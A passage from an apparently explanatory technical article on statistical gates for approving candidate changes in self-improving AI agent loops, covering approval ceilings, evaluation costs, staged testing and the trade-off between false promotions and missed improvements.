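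### When a gate can no longer approve anything

Cai and colleagues' two-gate rule, which cannot approve improvements to a nearly perfect agent, has a more predictable limit. The researchers prove that approvals stop once the agent's average score reaches

1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where Z is again the agent's failure rate, δ is the change allowed on the tasks it handles, and ε is a combined margin for measurement error.

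Suppose every task is a pass or a fail, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.02. For an agent with 90% success, the ceiling is 1 − 0.90 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935, so the rule can still approve an improvement, but only if the candidate repairs about two thirds of the failures. For an agent with 95% success, the ceiling is 0.9325, which is below the agent's current success rate, so the rule cannot approve any candidate. Repairing every failure and breaking nothing would add only five points, and the rule requires more than 6.75 to cover possible losses and errors.

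An ε of two points is optimistic because, with 500 recorded cases and 95% confidence in each estimate, the errors in measuring the failure rate and the change on handled tasks add up to about 12 points. The ceiling then falls to about 84% success, even if repeated runs always gave the same results.

Cai and colleagues offer an alternative rule that uses the candidate's measured losses instead of the largest loss allowed. Let L be the gain from tasks the incumbent fails, and D the average fall in score on the tasks it handles, with rises counted as zero. The alternative rule requires D to stay within a set limit and

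L − (1 − Z)D > 0

after subtracting margins for error. Suppose a candidate repairs half the failures of the agent with 95% success, which adds 2.5 points, and breaks 0.5% of the handled tasks, which costs slightly less than half a point. The alternative rule can approve this gain of two points if the margins total less than that. Given the same data and limits, it approves everything the two-gate rule does and has the same bound on wrong approvals, so it looks like the better choice for an agent that already performs well.

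It still needs precise measurements, because no gain can be larger than the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed failure rate, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by this gap. In their worked example, the data their rule needs grows roughly with the square of that figure, so halving the gap would require about four times as many runs.

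In the data-science experiment, the gate also rejected a good candidate. Its repairs appeared to raise the overall score by 14.6 points on the 48 validation tasks, but after allowing for the margin of error, the gain was only certain to be at least 3.8 points, below the required five. Fresh runs on 56 separate tasks later confirmed an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks, but the loop had adopted nothing from that group of candidates.

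### The cost of evaluation

Reducing such errors takes more test runs, which already account for most of a loop's computation. In one run on a suite of 100 contract cases, Wahi counted about 15,000 tokens for diagnosing failures, writing a patch and reviewing it, and about 45 million for evaluation, or 3,000 times as many. Wahi has full figures for only this run and treats the ratio as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

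The whole Darwin Gödel Machine run cost about $22,000, and evaluating an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Cai and colleagues' formula requires 4,600 cases to estimate a failure rate to within two percentage points. At the same price per task, that would cost about $27,000 per agent, which few developers could afford for every candidate.

Evaluating agents in stages avoids much of the computation. In the SWE-bench run, every new agent attempted ten tasks. Those that could still edit code attempted 50 more, and only agents that solved over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked in the top two attempted another 140. About half of the 80 agents passed the first stage, so the first two stages required about 2,850 task runs. Testing every agent on all 200 tasks would have required 16,000.

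A small first stage can also stop a good agent. On Polyglot, an agent had to solve more than four of the first ten tasks to reach the next stage. The best agent solved 38% of tasks, and an agent with that success rate would fail this test about two times in three if the ten tasks were typical. The archive makes this error less harmful, because an agent stopped early can still become a parent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and mostly chooses those that have done well so far, so an agent that fails nine tasks in a row gets few further tests. Its SWE-bench search used 517 processor-hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both searches ran 800 task evaluations, so the difference in processor time probably came mainly from running edits and tests in parallel. Better use of those evaluations may explain why the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent was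 slightly better.

Some early stopping does not change the decision. PACE, for example, can stop once its wealth would stay below the threshold even if every remaining case were a win.

The order of the checks also affects how much computation they use. If they reject candidates independently, the most efficient order starts with the check with the lowest ratio of computation to chance of rejection. By Wahi's figures, diagnosis, drafting and review together use so few tokens that review would save tokens even if it stopped only one in 3,000 patches that the full evaluation would have rejected.

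An agent can fail a small test because of a trivial fault rather than a lack of ability. The first Hyperagents agent scored zero on predicting paper acceptance because its answers were in the wrong format. Any agent that failed the first small test also received zero on all remaining tasks. When a fault is this easy to fix, returning the candidate with an explanation makes more sense than discarding it.

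### Weighing a false promotion against a missed improvement

When a gate rejects a good candidate, a known fault stays in the deployed system. For example, if the rejected prompt would have stopped the agent from looking up the wrong merchant's order, customers keep getting wrong answers until another fix passes the gate.

Let B be the benefit of promoting a good candidate now, C the harm from promoting a bad one, and p the probability that the candidate is good, given its test results. Promotion is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

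p > C / (B + C)

In an illustrative case, a company has 10,000 conversations a day, and a good candidate would resolve 100 more complaints a day. If the gate rejects it, an equivalent fix takes another 30 days, so B is 3,000 complaints. A bad candidate resolves 100 fewer a day until the team withdraws it after 14 days, so C is 1,400. The company should then promote any candidate with at least a 32% chance of being good. If a bad candidate also pays out refunds wrongly, and the company considers this 20 times as harmful, the required probability rises to 90%.

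The probability that a candidate is good depends on the proposer as well as the test. Suppose a lax gate approves 80% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones, while a strict gate approves 30% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones. The table shows the net benefit per 100 candidates, in resolved complaints.

| Good candidates per 100 | Harm per bad promotion | Lax gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
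| 10 | 1,400 | −13,800 | +7,740 |
| 50 | 1,400 | +99,000 | +44,300 |
| 50 | 28,000 | −300,000 | +31,000 |

The lax gate does better when more than about 21% of candidates are good if the harm is lower, or more than 84% if it is higher. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, 26% to 39% of outputs met the target, so a similar proposer would justify the lax gate for harmless wording changes but not for changes to refunds. Including reviewers' time, which the calculation leaves out, would favour the strict gate somewhat.

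A developer can also keep testing a promising candidate instead of rejecting it. Under PACE, a candidate with five wins and one loss would need only five more straight wins on new cases to be promoted. Meanwhile, a person can limit the damage from the known fault, for example by making the agent transfer affected conversations to staff.

To set the threshold well, a developer needs to know how often the gate rejects good candidates. Customer complaints may reveal a bad promotion, but they won't reveal an improvement that never went live. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend testing both approved and rejected candidates on separate tasks. If few candidates are good, the proposer needs to be improved. If many are good but the gate still rejects them, the gate needs more evidence per candidate, and adding test cases is safer than lowering the standard.
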